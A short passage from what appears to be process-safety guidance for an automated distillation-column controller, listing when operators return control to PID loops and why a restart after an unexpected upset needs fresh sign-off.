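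| The interlock has to act | PID loops. Investigate, and reopen the decision to start |
| Somebody finds a bypass, or a file whose fingerprint doesn't match | PID loops. Repeat the PSSR's field checks |

An upset that develops faster than the simulator predicted is the most serious of these for the evidence as a whole, because the engineers used that simulator to train the controller, set the takeover pressure, test the safeguards and write the answers to the operators' test. If the pressure climbs from 9 to 10 bar in 30 seconds when the simulator predicted 50 seconds, all of that work needs checking, even if the operator acted in time and nothing was released.

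The shift supervisor should be able to order the return to the PID loops in any of these cases. Restarting version 14 requires the same signatures as starting it did. The area manager will be under some pressure to treat a restart as routine, because the column has already run on version 14 and the paperwork exists, but the people who wrote that paperwork didn't expect what the controller has just done.
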